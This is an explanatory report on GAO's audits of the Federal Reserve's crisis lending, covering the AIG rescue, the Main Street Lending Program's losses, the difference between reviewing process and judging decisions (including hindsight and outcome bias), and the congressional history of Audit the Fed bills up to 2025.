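Vendors posed a different conflict-of-interest problem, because the firms with the right expertise usually had other clients in the same markets. The New York Fed chose BlackRock to manage the AIG assets partly because BlackRock had already evaluated them for AIG. BlackRock and PIMCO both managed similar assets for other clients, whose interests could compete with the Fed's. The New York Fed used its contracts to limit this risk, for example by requiring some vendors to separate the staff working for the Fed from their other staff, or to restrict the personal trading of the staff working for the Fed.

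The bank was slower to find out whether vendors were complying. In December 2008 it asked 13 of them to disclose conflicts and explain how they would manage them. Five replied in writing, and only a few of those sent a detailed plan. One vendor, which held assets in custody for several programs, said it knew of no conflicts. One of its affiliates began borrowing from a program that month, but the bank's ethics officer learned of this only in December 2010, when the Board published the borrowers' names. Bank staff said the vendor had barriers in place to keep sensitive information from the affiliate. Some on-site inspections took place 12 to 14 months into a contract, when use of the programs was already falling. GAO found no case in which a vendor's conflict had compromised the Fed's policy goals, but because the checks came so late, it is hard to be confident that there were none.

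The directors of the Reserve Banks attracted the most public suspicion. The chief executive of JPMorgan Chase sat on the New York bank's board while his company was both a borrower and a vendor. Lehman's chief executive was also a New York director, but his firm still failed. According to GAO, directors did not decide which programs to authorize, what the terms would be or who could borrow. Some helped oversee how the bank managed operational risk, and bank staff consulted directors and other executives about market conditions.

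GAO's *Federal Reserve Bank Governance* (October 2011) examined the directors at all 12 Reserve Banks. The auditors read three years of board minutes, interviewed directors and officials at each bank, and surveyed the 105 directors who had served throughout 2010. Of the 91 who responded, 56 had experience in financial markets. The auditors concluded that directors of every class can have ties to the financial sector, including those whose job is to represent the public. These ties can look like conflicts of interest when a director's company borrows from the Fed, even if there is no actual conflict.

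A Reserve Bank can ask the Board to waive its conflict rules for a director. Officials said this was rare, and most of the banks had no formal process for it. GAO recommended that they create one and disclose waivers where appropriate. It also recommended that the banks search more widely for directors, state directors' role in bank supervision in the bylaws, and post bylaws, ethics policies and committee assignments online. The Board agreed with all four recommendations.

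By then the rules for directors had tightened somewhat. The Dodd-Frank Act had barred directors who represent commercial banks from helping to choose a Reserve Bank's president, and the New York Fed had limited them to two of the five seats on the committee that oversees its audits and operational risk.

### No losses, and no total for the risk

Every emergency program closed by July 2011 had ended without a loss. The Fed expected no losses on the balances still outstanding, mainly loans to the Maiden Lane companies and $13 billion in the Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility.

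That good result does not show that the risk had been small. In January 2009 the New York bank estimated that it could lose about $35 billion on the Commercial Paper Funding Facility, nearly three times the bank's capital, in a bad scenario of a kind it expected once in a hundred years. (Its staff pointed out that a central bank's capital does not measure its ability to bear losses.) Nobody produced a similar estimate for the Term Auction Facility, either of the main programs for dealers, or the money market fund facility in Boston. The Board therefore authorized and changed programs without ever seeing an estimate of the Fed's total potential losses across them.

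Fed staff considered it unnecessary to estimate total losses where borrowers had pledged collateral worth more than their loans, because the haircuts already allowed for a fall in prices. GAO answered that the haircuts reflected past price movements, not what might happen in a financial crisis. GAO's argument seems stronger, especially as the Fed was telling the largest banks it supervised to run the same kind of test on themselves. The New York Fed tracked how far collateral might fall short of the loans to particular firms, but it considered this a rough guide and did not use it to estimate total losses.

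This was partly because the New York bank had very few people to do the work. Its credit risk group had around 10 employees when the crisis began. By October 2009 the division that replaced it had about 24, but use of many of the programs was already winding down.

The auditors also found weaknesses in how the New York Fed checked collateral. At first, a dealer could pledge assets whose value depended closely on the dealer's own financial health, so the collateral might have lost its value just when the Fed needed it. No rule expressly barred the clearing banks that handled Primary Dealer Credit Facility loans from using a dealer's own prices for its collateral. The New York Fed did not start checking BlackRock's valuations of the Bear Stearns assets until the second quarter of 2009. The Fed's own auditors and reviewers had spotted these weaknesses too, and the Reserve Banks generally fixed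 them within a year.

None of this appears to have affected repayment. In the data for the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, GAO found the wrong haircut in about 2 percent of cases. In 50 of the 1,376 loans, the borrower had posted too little collateral, and the combined shortfall was about 0.1 percent of all the lending. GAO could not tell whether the clearing banks had priced the collateral consistently, because the records were not detailed enough.

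### Who could borrow, and on what terms

In each broad program, firms that met the published requirements could generally borrow at the same interest rate and against the same kinds of collateral. One Board official said there would have been no time to negotiate separate terms with so many borrowers. GAO told a House subcommittee in October 2011 that the errors it had found were infrequent and did not appear to reflect intentional favoritism.

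US branches and subsidiaries of foreign firms received about 65 percent of Term Auction Facility lending and sold about 60 percent of the debt that the Commercial Paper Funding Facility bought. The rules allowed this. Federal law gives US branches of foreign banks equal access to the discount window, and the Board applied the same principle to the auctions. Fed officials also said that the markets they wanted to support were global and that foreign firms lent heavily to American households and businesses.

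GAO had more difficulty checking how borrowers were treated when Reserve Banks used their discretion to turn them away. A bank could qualify for the Term Auction Facility and still seem at risk of failing before an 84-day loan came due. Reserve Banks restricted at least 30 institutions for reasons like this, barring most of them from the auctions and limiting the others to shorter loans. Fed staff suggested in a November 2007 memo, before the first auction, that the Federal Reserve System could develop rules for such cases, but it never did. When GAO asked for a list of the restrictions, the Board supplied one but could not confirm that it was complete.

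The New York bank also placed special restrictions on 2 of the 20 primary dealers, the firms that trade directly with it, and its staff described those decisions as ad hoc. These restrictions may all have been sensible, but without written criteria or a full list, neither GAO nor the Fed could establish whether two equally weak banks in different parts of the country had received the same treatment.

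### Decisions the Fed could not document

In September and November 2008 the Board used section 13(3) to let the New York Fed lend to the London subsidiaries of the primary dealers Merrill Lynch, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup. It also approved loans to US subsidiaries of all but Citigroup. The terms resembled those of the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, but Board officials told GAO that legally these were separate actions to help four particular firms.

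A law passed in October 2008 required the Board to report its justification each time it used section 13(3). The Board mentioned these loans only briefly in its reports. A September press release had said that the credit would support Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley while they became bank holding companies. When GAO asked for a fuller explanation, officials cited severe strains in the markets and fears that the dealers might fail. They could not provide a document explaining why the Board had chosen these four firms, and they acknowledged that the Board had not written a detailed memo for every use of its emergency power.

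GAO could not tell how the loans to these dealers met the legal tests, though it did not find that they failed them. It is quite plausible that the dealers were in danger in the weeks after Lehman's collapse and that the loans did meet the tests. GAO's criticism is more limited than a finding that the loans were illegal, but it is still serious for lending that peaked at $41 billion.

The other main case concerned the Commercial Paper Funding Facility. Commercial paper is short-term debt that companies sell to investors. Some of it comes from conduits, companies that a bank or insurer sponsors to hold assets and finance them by selling paper backed by those assets. In January 2009 the Board changed the rules to exclude conduits that had been inactive before the facility existed, because it wanted the facility to be a temporary backstop, not a new source of funding.

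The New York bank found that the new rule would probably have excluded three conduits already using the facility. Its staff decided the rule applied only to new applicants but encouraged all three conduits to borrow less. Two left within a few months. The third, which AIG sponsored, kept borrowing at similar levels until a week before the facility closed in February 2010.

New York Fed staff explained that this was part of their overall management of the assistance to AIG, and that they had kept Board staff informed. The decision may well have been justified, since excluding the conduit could have increased AIG's need for other Fed loans. But neither the Board nor the New York Fed could readily produce a record of the decision, and GAO could not establish whether the right policymakers had been consulted.

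GAO compared this with an unusual use of the swap lines, which the Fed had designed to help foreign central banks lend dollars broadly to institutions that were short of them. In October 2008 the Swiss National Bank announced that it would use some of its dollars to help rescue a single bank, UBS. Board staff said they had informally raised the plan beforehand with a few members of the Federal Open Market Committee, who had no objection, and that the rules did not require them to do so.

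### The seven recommendations and what became of them

GAO made seven recommendations to the Board. In its written reply, the Board promised to give them serious attention and to "strongly consider" how to respond. It agreed that the recommendations would help in a future crisis and said that work on some of the issues had already begun. The table summarizes what happened next, according to GAO's page for tracking its recommendations.

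| Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Tell staff how to seek competition, limit contract length and record their efforts when hiring vendors in an emergency | Implemented: the Reserve Banks revised their model purchasing guidelines in June 2013 |
| Use the experience of the crisis when revising conflict rules for staff | Implemented: the Fed revised its rules on stock ownership in July 2011 |
| Complete a full policy on vendors' conflicts of interest at the New York bank | Implemented: a revised purchasing policy took effect in August 2013 |
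| Give Reserve Banks clearer guidance on restricting riskier borrowers and documenting the decision | Implemented: the 2020 pandemic facilities had fixed terms that left no such discretion |
| Plan how to estimate and track possible losses across all emergency lending | Implemented: the Fed estimated and tracked losses for the 2020 facilities, including in severe scenarios |
| Set out how the Board will document its reasons for each use of section 13(3) | Implemented: the Board adopted a rule in December 2015 |
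| Document which decisions Reserve Banks must take to the Board or the Federal Open Market Committee | Open |

Implementing six of seven recommendations is a good record on paper, though some of the successes are stronger than others. The work on losses seems to have made a practical difference. In 2020 the Fed used its loss scenarios to decide how much the Treasury should invest in the facilities to absorb losses, and later to adjust the terms of some facilities. But GAO didn't have the evidence it needed to close that recommendation until another crisis, nine years after the audit.

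The recommendation on riskier borrowers also stayed open until the pandemic. The Fed met it by removing the discretion instead of explaining how to use it. Fixed terms prevent inconsistent treatment, but they would be less suitable for a program like the Term Auction Facility, where a Reserve Bank has to judge whether a particular bank will stay sound until it repays.

GAO's decision to close the recommendation on vendors' conflicts of interest is harder to understand. GAO cites the New York bank's new limits on the length of emergency contracts and its advice to include a right to end them early, but those changes address the lack of competition. GAO does not mention conflicts of interest in its explanation, so it is unclear whether the bank ever adopted the policy GAO had asked for.

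The open recommendation arose from cases like the AIG conduit, in which New York staff had no written guidance on whether they needed the Board's approval. GAO last asked the Board about it in June 2021 and received no new information. GAO still listed the recommendation as open in December 2025, more than 14 years after making it.

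## The difference between checking a process and judging a decision

Most of GAO's criticisms in its 2011 audit of the crisis programs concerned procedure, such as missing records and contracts awarded without competition. The auditors said much less about whether the Fed had made good decisions. Much of the disagreement about how far an audit should go comes from questions that fall between procedure and substance.

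### Six questions about one loan

If the Fed has made an emergency loan to a failing firm, a reviewer could ask six questions about it. The table lists them from least to most intrusive.

| Question | What the reviewer would examine |
|---|---|
| Was it lawful? | The statute, the governors' votes and the findings the law requires |
| Did officials record it? | Documents from the time that give the reasons and the evidence |
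| Did they treat like cases alike? | The terms that firms in a similar position received |
| Was the choice reasonable on what they knew? | The evidence and alternatives officials had, and their reasons for choosing as they did |
| Did it work? | What happened afterwards, compared with what would probably have happened without the loan |
| Was it right? | All of the above, plus the reviewer's own view of how much risk was worth taking |

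For credit facilities, the law mostly allows only process reviews, which go no further than checking for equal treatment. A review becomes a full merits review when the reviewer asks whether the decision was right, because answering that requires working out what they would have done instead.

A review of whether a choice was reasonable is harder to classify. The reviewer does not have to pick the best option, because several may be reasonable. Lending $85 billion and stopping at $60 billion could both pass. But the reviewer has to decide which options count as reasonable, and one with strong opinions could accept only a single choice. Someone who wants to protect the Fed's discretion can therefore object that this is in effect a merits review, while someone who wants more oversight can answer that without it, no auditor examines the substance of what the Fed did.

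Whether a program worked is, strictly speaking, a question about the economy and not about the officials, since both sensible and careless programs can succeed or fail. But politicians and newspapers are likely to judge the officials by the answer.

Even the less intrusive questions require some judgment, for example about whether circumstances were exigent or whether two failing firms were really alike.

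### A good decision that loses money

Suppose officials can make a loan that has a 30 percent chance of losing $1 billion. Without the loan, there is a 20 percent chance of a financial accident that would cost $10 billion, and the loan removes that danger. The expected loss from each choice is the size of the possible loss multiplied by its probability:

Lending: 0.30 × $1 billion = $0.3 billion

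Not lending: 0.20 × $10 billion = $2 billion

Lending is better by $1.7 billion on average, so it is a good decision even if the borrower never repays.

Now suppose the borrower defaults. A reviewer sees a $1 billion loss and no accident, and may conclude that officials wasted the money. In one sense they probably did, because if the two risks are independent, there was an 80 percent chance that the accident would not have happened even without the loan. But the officials could not know whether it would happen when they made the loan, and the reviewer cannot find out later because the loan removed the danger.

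The reviewer only needs to check whether officials had good grounds for thinking that the chance of the accident was well above 3 percent, which is much easier than establishing whether it was really 20 percent. If the accident would cost $10 billion, the loan is worth making at any chance above 3 percent, so an expert who puts the chance at 10 percent and another who puts it at 30 percent should still agree about the loan.

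The example leaves out moral hazard, the danger that a rescue encourages other firms to take more risks because they expect help too. If this loan added more than $1.7 billion to the expected cost of future crises, making it would be a bad decision after all. A reviewer could reasonably ask whether officials had considered this risk.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Two biases make it hard to judge past decisions fairly. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was. Outcome bias leads people to think worse of a decision because it turned out badly, even if they know everything the decision-maker knew.

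*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes an experiment in which students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one, so three of those groups got a false ending. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the passage.

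Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. False endings had a similar effect. The estimated chance of a Gurkha victory, for example, rose from 21.3 percent to 38.4 percent among students who read that it had happened.

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment using four events, which gave 24 comparisons. The reported outcome seemed more likely in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read of a British victory rated the importance of British officers having learned caution after early defeats at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.11. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but they still overestimated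 what they would have known.

Replications of these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, from 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The successful study repeated the second experiment and found an effect of 0.6 standard deviations. The size of the bias is uncertain, but researchers have found it in so many other settings that it would be unwise to assume auditors are immune.

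A shift of 10.8 points can change a verdict. Take the $1 billion loan again, and a reviewer who knows that the borrower defaulted and that no accident happened. If hindsight raises the apparent chance of default from 30 to 40.8 percent and lowers the apparent chance of an accident from 20 to 9.2 percent, the advantage of lending shrinks from $1.7 billion to about $0.5 billion. If the possible accident had been $4 billion instead of $10 billion, the same shift would make a good decision look like a slightly bad one. (This applies an average from experiments on students to an invented loan, so it is only an illustration.)

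Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, studied outcome bias in five experiments with undergraduates, who read about medical decisions and monetary gambles and how they had turned out. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients. The students knew this risk, so the result of one operation gave them no new information about whether the doctor had chosen well. They still tended to rate the thinking behind a decision as better when the outcome was good, even though those who gave an opinion felt that outcomes should not count.

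The first of those experiments had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 and found the same bias. In another set of studies, *Consumer Evaluations of Decision Makers When Process Conflicts with Outcome*, participants judged a federal dam manager who had decided to hold back excess water. The researchers varied the likelihood of rain, which determined whether the decision made sense, independently of whether heavy rain then fell, and again found strong evidence of outcome bias.

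A reviewer can reduce hindsight bias by going back to memos, forecasts and market prices from the time. These records help less against outcome bias, which Baron and Hershey's students showed even though they had all the relevant information. One possible remedy is to give the file to some reviewers who do not know how the decision turned out. This would be impossible for a famous rescue but practical for a sample of small loans.

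### The audit of the AIG rescue

In January 2010 the Federal Reserve (2010) wrote that it would welcome a full GAO review of its part in rescuing AIG. GAO began work that March at the request of members of Congress. GAO's *Financial Crisis* (2011) examined the decisions themselves in much more depth than the audit of the crisis programs had.

AIG had sold about 20 financial institutions credit default swaps, which work like insurance against losses on bonds. As mortgage-related bonds lost value and rating agencies downgraded AIG, the company had to hand over more and more cash as collateral. The Board approved an $85 billion loan on September 16, 2008, the day after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy.

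GAO examined whether the Fed had alternatives. Over the previous weekend, AIG had identified at least $30 billion in private money, but estimates of its needs ran as high as $124 billion. The New York Fed did not start trying to arrange a private loan until September 15. GAO concluded that because there had been warning signs for months, the New York Fed could have eased the time pressure by starting sooner and collecting information for possible lenders.

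That is a judgment about the substance of what officials did, and it is open to hindsight bias. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." New York Fed officials told the auditors that the Fed did not supervise AIG, and that for most of 2008 they had been busy watching four large investment banks in case another one collapsed. Still, GAO's criticism seems at least partly fair, because a New York Fed memo described AIG's supply of cash as precarious on September 2, two weeks before the loan.

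The auditors also compared officials' explanations with the documents. The interest rate on the New York Fed's loan to AIG was two percentage points higher than in the failed private plan, although the New York Fed had said publicly that the rates were the same. AIG also had to pay 8.5 percent on money it had not yet borrowed, which the private plan did not require. Officials said that an adviser had raised the interest rate because the loan had become riskier after Lehman's failure, but they could not explain the charge on unused credit. GAO did not say what AIG should have paid.

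The audit's most delicate subject was Maiden Lane III, the company the New York Fed set up in November 2008 to get AIG out of many of its swaps. The company bought the bonds those swaps covered from 16 of AIG's trading partners, who also kept the collateral AIG had already given them. In total, the partners received about $62.1 billion, essentially the full face value of the bonds, and about 76 percent of that came from the New York Fed.

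Officials had considered two other designs. In one, the trading partners would have lent some of the money and taken losses once AIG's $5 billion contribution ran out. This would have protected the Fed better, but an adviser thought the negotiations could take a year or more, and the New York Fed wanted a deal before AIG announced its quarterly results on November 10. The New York Fed rejected the idea without asking the trading partners. In the other, the new company would have taken over AIG's swaps without buying the bonds, but officials did not think they had the legal authority to do this.

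The Board approved Maiden Lane III on the understanding that the New York Fed would negotiate discounts. An adviser had outlined possible savings of between $1.1 billion and $6.4 billion. New York Fed officials said they had contacted eight firms, only one of which was willing to consider a discount. GAO interviewed 14 of the 16 firms, and only five said the New York Fed had raised discounts with them. One firm said it had offered a 2 percent discount, but the New York Fed replied that it had decided to pay the full value. Officials argued that they had little bargaining power and that missing the deadline would have cost more than the largest discount they could hope for.

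It was also unclear what equal treatment meant. The New York Fed treated the firms alike in that each received roughly face value. But a few weeks earlier, AIG's collateral had covered 44 percent of one firm's losses and 197 percent of another's, so the same offer was probably worth much more to some firms than to others. Officials said they had no time to negotiate separate deals.

GAO reconstructed the New York Fed's options and tested officials' reasons against the files and outsiders' accounts. It did not say that the New York Fed should have insisted on discounts or chosen another design, and it made no new recommendations. This was largely a review of whether the choices were reasonable, and it is good evidence that GAO can do such a review without taking over the decision. The Fed's general counsel thanked GAO for a thorough review and generally accepted its lessons.

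GAO found the Fed's actions generally consistent with existing law, but the legality of the AIG loan's terms stayed in dispute for years. In 2015 a judge of the US Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Fed had no power to demand a 79.9 percent stake in AIG in return for the loan, but awarded no damages. An appeals court threw out that ruling in 2017 because the shareholder that sued lacked standing to bring the claim.

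AIG and the Maiden Lane companies eventually repaid all the Fed's loans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG*. That is welcome, but neither repayment nor a loss would prove whether the rescue was wise.

### What the Main Street losses show

In 2020 the Fed authorized 13 facilities to keep credit flowing during the pandemic. GAO published six reports between December 2020 and June 2026 on the nine that received money under the CARES Act, covering both process and results.

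The checks on process had good results. The division of the Federal Reserve Board that oversees the Reserve Banks found 20 ways to improve the facilities' internal controls, and GAO reported in June 2026 that the Reserve Banks had addressed all of them. The last one concerned a model for judging the credit quality of loans. The Fed found these problems itself and GAO checked the follow-up, so the results are better evidence of the Fed's internal oversight than of GAO's ability to find faults.

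The Main Street Lending Program, whose loans came to $16.6 billion, had more mixed results. The table uses figures from three of GAO's reports.

| Date | Repaid in full | Ended in losses | Still outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 33% | 2.5% | 64% |
| August 2024 | 46% | 8% | 46% |
| January 2026 | 70% | 16% | 14%, past their original due dates |

(The share with losses in January 2026 was about 16.5 percent, which GAO gives as 16 percent in its summary and 17 percent in the main text.)

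An auditor who judged the program in August 2023 would have found losses on one loan in 40. By January 2026, the share had risen to about one in six. The decision to create the program was the same in both years, so we cannot use the increase to determine whether that decision was good.

The Fed had written off $1.3 billion by January 2026. It had also sold loans originally worth $1.4 billion back to the banks that made them, for an average of about 50 cents per dollar still owed. But the program had collected $1.89 billion in interest by August 2024, according to GAO, and that income offsets much of the loss.

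These losses alone are very weak evidence about officials' judgment. Congress had provided money to absorb losses, and a program that lends to struggling businesses in a pandemic and loses nothing has probably turned away many of the firms it was meant to help. The losses are better compared with what officials expected in 2020 than with zero.

Rising interest rates also seem to have contributed. The loans had variable rates, and the median rate rose from about 3 percent in 2021 to about 8.5 percent in December 2023. In GAO's statistical model, each additional percentage point was associated with an 18 percent higher risk that a loan would go bad in a given month, though the model was not designed to identify causes.

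Officials can't fairly be blamed for failing to predict in 2020 how far rates would rise, but it is reasonable to ask whether they considered the possibility, because they had chosen variable rates and left 70 percent of the principal for a single payment at the end. Among borrowers whose loans were still active a month before that payment was due, about 70 percent failed to make it on time. But many stronger borrowers had probably refinanced and left the program by then, so that figure makes the design look worse than it was.

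Some evidence also suggests that the program helped. In a survey of for-profit borrowers that GAO published in 2021, an estimated 88 percent said the program had been "very important" in keeping their operations going. But borrowers are not neutral judges of a loan they wanted, and the survey cannot show how many would have survived without it.

Repayment figures also don't show whether the Fed lent too little. The nine facilities could have supported up to $1.95 trillion in transactions but carried out only about $41 billion. One of them, which could have bought bonds directly from large companies, bought nothing. Its existence may have been enough to reassure investors, or its terms may have been too strict.

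Losses are more useful for choosing which loan files to review. Loans from banks with less than $1 billion in assets had about a 35 percent higher risk of going bad in a given month than loans from banks with $10 billion to $250 billion, even after GAO adjusted for the borrower's revenue, region and industry. The banks kept only 5 percent of each loan, so they had less reason than usual to be careful. A reviewer could sample the smaller banks' loans and check how well the banks assessed the borrowers, given what they knew in 2020.

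### Two legal standards

American courts often have to review a decision without making it again. Two of the standards they use are helpful models for an auditor.

The business judgment rule protects company directors from liability for decisions that turn out badly. A court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder can overcome that presumption, the court will leave almost any rational decision alone.

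In *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a 1985 Delaware case, the directors of Trans Union lost that protection. They had approved the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, relying mainly on a 20-minute talk by its chief executive, with no study of what the company was worth. The price was well above the market price of the shares and may have been a good one. The court still found the directors grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves properly.

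Arbitrary-and-capricious review comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 and applies to federal agencies. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court said that an agency must examine the relevant evidence and explain its choice satisfactorily. A court can reject the decision if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. In this case, the government had dropped a rule requiring either automatic seat belts or airbags in new cars because it doubted that the belts would do much good. The Court sent the decision back because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone, but it did not order the agency to require them.

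Under both standards, courts judge decision-makers on what they knew at the time, which gives some protection against hindsight bias. But an agency has to justify its choice and address important alternatives, while directors mostly have to show that they took the decision seriously. The arbitrary-and-capricious standard seems the better model for auditing the Fed because taxpayers cannot opt out of an emergency loan the way shareholders can sell their shares if they dislike how directors take risks. And since GAO can only make recommendations, it can demand good reasons with little danger of taking control of the Fed's decisions.

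Maiden Lane III would probably pass such a test. Officials compared three designs and gave reasons for their choice. They also estimated that the bonds would be worth about $2.7 billion more than the New York Fed's loan, even under extreme economic stress. The charge on AIG's unused credit would probably fail, because nobody could explain it.

An auditor using this standard would also expect more from the Fed's records. Board officials told GAO that they had not needed to assemble the evidence for the AIG decisions because the people involved understood it well. They said staff could produce documents later, much as they might in a lawsuit. But a court reviewing an agency's decision generally considers the reasons the agency gave when it acted, not better ones its lawyers think of afterwards.

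### Good paperwork for a bad decision

An agency can follow every procedure and still make a bad decision. If officials know that auditors will look for a memo and a list of alternatives, they can write both after they have made up their minds. Company boards responded to *Van Gorkom* partly by paying investment banks for opinions that a price was fair, and probably not all of those opinions led to better decisions.

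This is a serious objection to a review that only checks the records. It is weaker when the reviewer also judges whether the decision was reasonable, because that requires testing the paperwork against other evidence. GAO did this with AIG when it compared the Fed's interest rate with the private plan's and asked the trading partners about discounts. Officials can write a misleading memo, but it is harder to make it fit the emails, the market prices and the memories of people outside the agency.

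Reviewers can also check written forecasts against outcomes over time. If officials estimate that a loan has a 30 percent chance of failing, one failure is very weak evidence that the estimate was wrong. If eight out of ten such loans fail, the estimates were probably too low. If the estimates were right and the loans independent, the chance of at least eight failures would be under 0.2 percent. But loans made in the same crisis tend to fail together, so a fair test would need decisions from several crises.

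Checking the process would still miss some bad decisions, because officials can study the evidence honestly, explain themselves well and choose badly. Congress can respond by questioning them in public or changing the law. An auditor could catch every such mistake only by deciding each case again, and might not decide it any better.

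## The campaign for a full audit

Supporters of the Audit the Fed campaign want GAO to be able to examine any question about the Fed, including whether its interest-rate decisions were right. Members of Congress have proposed this for decades. The House has twice passed a standalone bill to allow it, each time by more than three to one, but the Senate has never approved it.

### From H.R. 28 to Ron Paul's bill

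In 1993 the House Banking Committee considered H.R. 28, which would have removed every restriction on GAO's audits of the Fed. Greenspan (1993), then the Fed's chairman, testified that October on the proposal to widen GAO's authority and other proposals, including one to make the Fed disclose more about its monetary policy discussions. Two days later, Robert McTeer, the president of the Dallas Reserve Bank, warned colleagues on a conference call, "If we keep stonewalling, we're going to be in trouble" (Lutterbeck, *Opening Doors at the Federal Reserve Bank*, 1994).

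GAO stood to gain a great deal of power from the bill, but Comptroller General Charles Bowsher did not ask for it, according to American Banker's *GAO Chief Urges Safeguards on Any Expanded Audit of Fed*. Bowsher told the committee that the question "ultimately depends on what Congress wants us to do". If Congress lifted the limits, he wanted GAO to withhold the identities of foreign central banks and governments, keep confidential documents secret, and wait before seeing some kinds of confidential information.

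H.R. 28 would also have required outside accounting firms to audit all the Reserve Banks every year. At the time, the Fed was only testing this at the Kansas City and Cleveland banks. Bowsher thought the outside audits would be useful, and they are now routine. Congress left the monetary policy exclusion in place.

Ron Paul, a Republican congressman from Texas, had introduced an audit bill as early as 1983, according to his ally Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky. The idea became popular only with the financial crisis. By ProPublica's count, the bill Paul introduced in February 2009, H.R. 1207, gained 321 cosponsors, including 142 Democrats. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Reserve Transparency Act of 2009* (2009), kept the requirement in section 714(b) that GAO audit the banking agencies and cut everything after it. That would have removed the four exclusions,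 but also the rule that GAO needs a regulator's written consent to examine an open bank on site. Later bills keep the consent rule.

### The 2010 compromise

A House committee added a more careful version of Paul's proposal to the House financial reform bill. In the Senate, Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, offered a broad audit amendment. Several senators told him they feared it would draw Congress into the day-to-day running of monetary policy. Sanders disagreed, but he rewrote the amendment.

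The new version ordered a one-time audit of the Fed's emergency actions and required the Fed to name the recipients by December 1, 2010. Sanders gave up the broader audit, but the new version required GAO to investigate conflicts of interest, which his original amendment would only have allowed it to do. Christopher Dodd, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, became a cosponsor. The Senate approved the amendment 96–0 on May 11, 2010, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 111th Congress* (2010).

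David Vitter, a Republican from Louisiana, thought a one-time retrospective audit was not enough and offered the House language as a separate amendment. The Senate rejected it 37–62 the same day (Senate Democrats, *Senate Roll Call Vote #00138*). Six Democrats voted for it and 11 Republicans voted against it (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 138*). Sanders also supported the amendment (The Washington Times, 2010).

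Vitter seems to have misdescribed his own amendment. He told the Senate that GAO still could not review discount window lending, open market operations or dealings with foreign governments. But the text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Restoring American Financial Stability Act of 2010* (2010), deleted the exclusions that covered all three. It replaced them with two narrower protections, which barred GAO from auditing unreleased transcripts or minutes and made it wait 180 days before releasing records about an individual market action.

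Vitter argued that nobody could use an audit to influence an interest-rate decision if the results came out half a year later. His point about publication is fair, but the 180-day delay applied to the release of records, not to GAO's access to them. Auditors could still have questioned Fed officials the week after a vote.

Negotiators left the House language out of the final Dodd-Frank Act. Barney Frank, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee at the time, later said that no negotiator from either party had proposed it. Congress settled on the one-time audit in section 1109 and the limited permanent powers in subsection (f). Mark Calabria of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained to The Washington Times that senators had left out monetary policy, the part of the Fed's work that people understood least. Sanders expected voters to demand more oversight once they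 saw what the first audit found.

### The votes from 2010 to 2016

| Date | Chamber | Measure | For–against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 11, 2010 | Senate | Sanders amendment: one-time audit of emergency actions | 96–0 | Approved |
| May 11, 2010 | Senate | Vitter amendment: audits of monetary policy, with some protections | 37–62 | Rejected |
| July 25, 2012 | House | H.R. 459 (Ron Paul): full audit | 327–98 | Passed |
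| September 17, 2014 | House | H.R. 24 (Paul Broun): full audit | 333–92 | Passed |
| January 12, 2016 | Senate | Motion to end debate on taking up S. 2232 (Rand Paul): full audit | 53–44 | Failed; needed 60 |

The House voted 327 to 98 in 2012 to require an audit of the Federal Reserve, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record. The Los Angeles Times' *House votes 327-98 to require audit of Federal Reserve* (2012) said the vote brought a once-fringe issue into the political mainstream. The House passed another audit bill in 2014 by 333 to 92 (Congressional Record, *Federal Reserve Transparency Act of 2014*, 2014), with 106 Democrats joining 227 Republicans in favor (ProPublica, *House Vote 504*). A 2016 House committee report misprints the 2014 vote as 33 to 92. The Senate acted on neither bill.

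These majorities probably overstate how much the House wanted the change. In the 2012 debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Federal Reserve Transparency Act of 2012* (2012), Frank said that nobody in the chamber expected the bill to become law. He had once proposed making the Fed's budget depend on yearly votes in Congress, which would have given Congress real leverage, and he pointed out that this proposal had failed. Frank was not neutral, since he opposed both ideas, but House members could easily vote for transparency when the Senate was likely to block the bill.

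The name "Audit the Fed" also helps the campaign. Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, complained in the January 2016 debate that a senator who can name a bill has a "tremendous advantage", because few people want to be against auditing the Fed.

The vote that followed split almost entirely by party (Congressional Record, 2016). Sanders and Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin were the only members of the Democratic caucus in favor, and Bob Corker of Tennessee was the only Republican against. Three senators were absent, but the motion would have failed even with all their votes. Brown noted that the bill lacked the protections for sensitive material, such as transcripts, that earlier versions had included. Barbara Boxer, a California Democrat who had supported the 2010 audit, opposed this bill partly because that audit had found no significant problems. Her description of the audit is too generous to the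 Fed, given what GAO found about contracts and missing records.

### The 2025 bills

Massie introduced the current House bill, again numbered H.R. 24, on January 3, 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Reserve Transparency Act of 2025* (2025) lists 38 cosponsors. Rand Paul, Ron Paul's son and a Republican senator from Kentucky, introduced S. 2327 on July 17. He also has a part in choosing GAO's head. The U.S. Senate's *Federal Reserve Transparency Act of 2025* (2025) lists six cosponsors. All 46 sponsors and cosponsors are Republicans, a big change from 2009.

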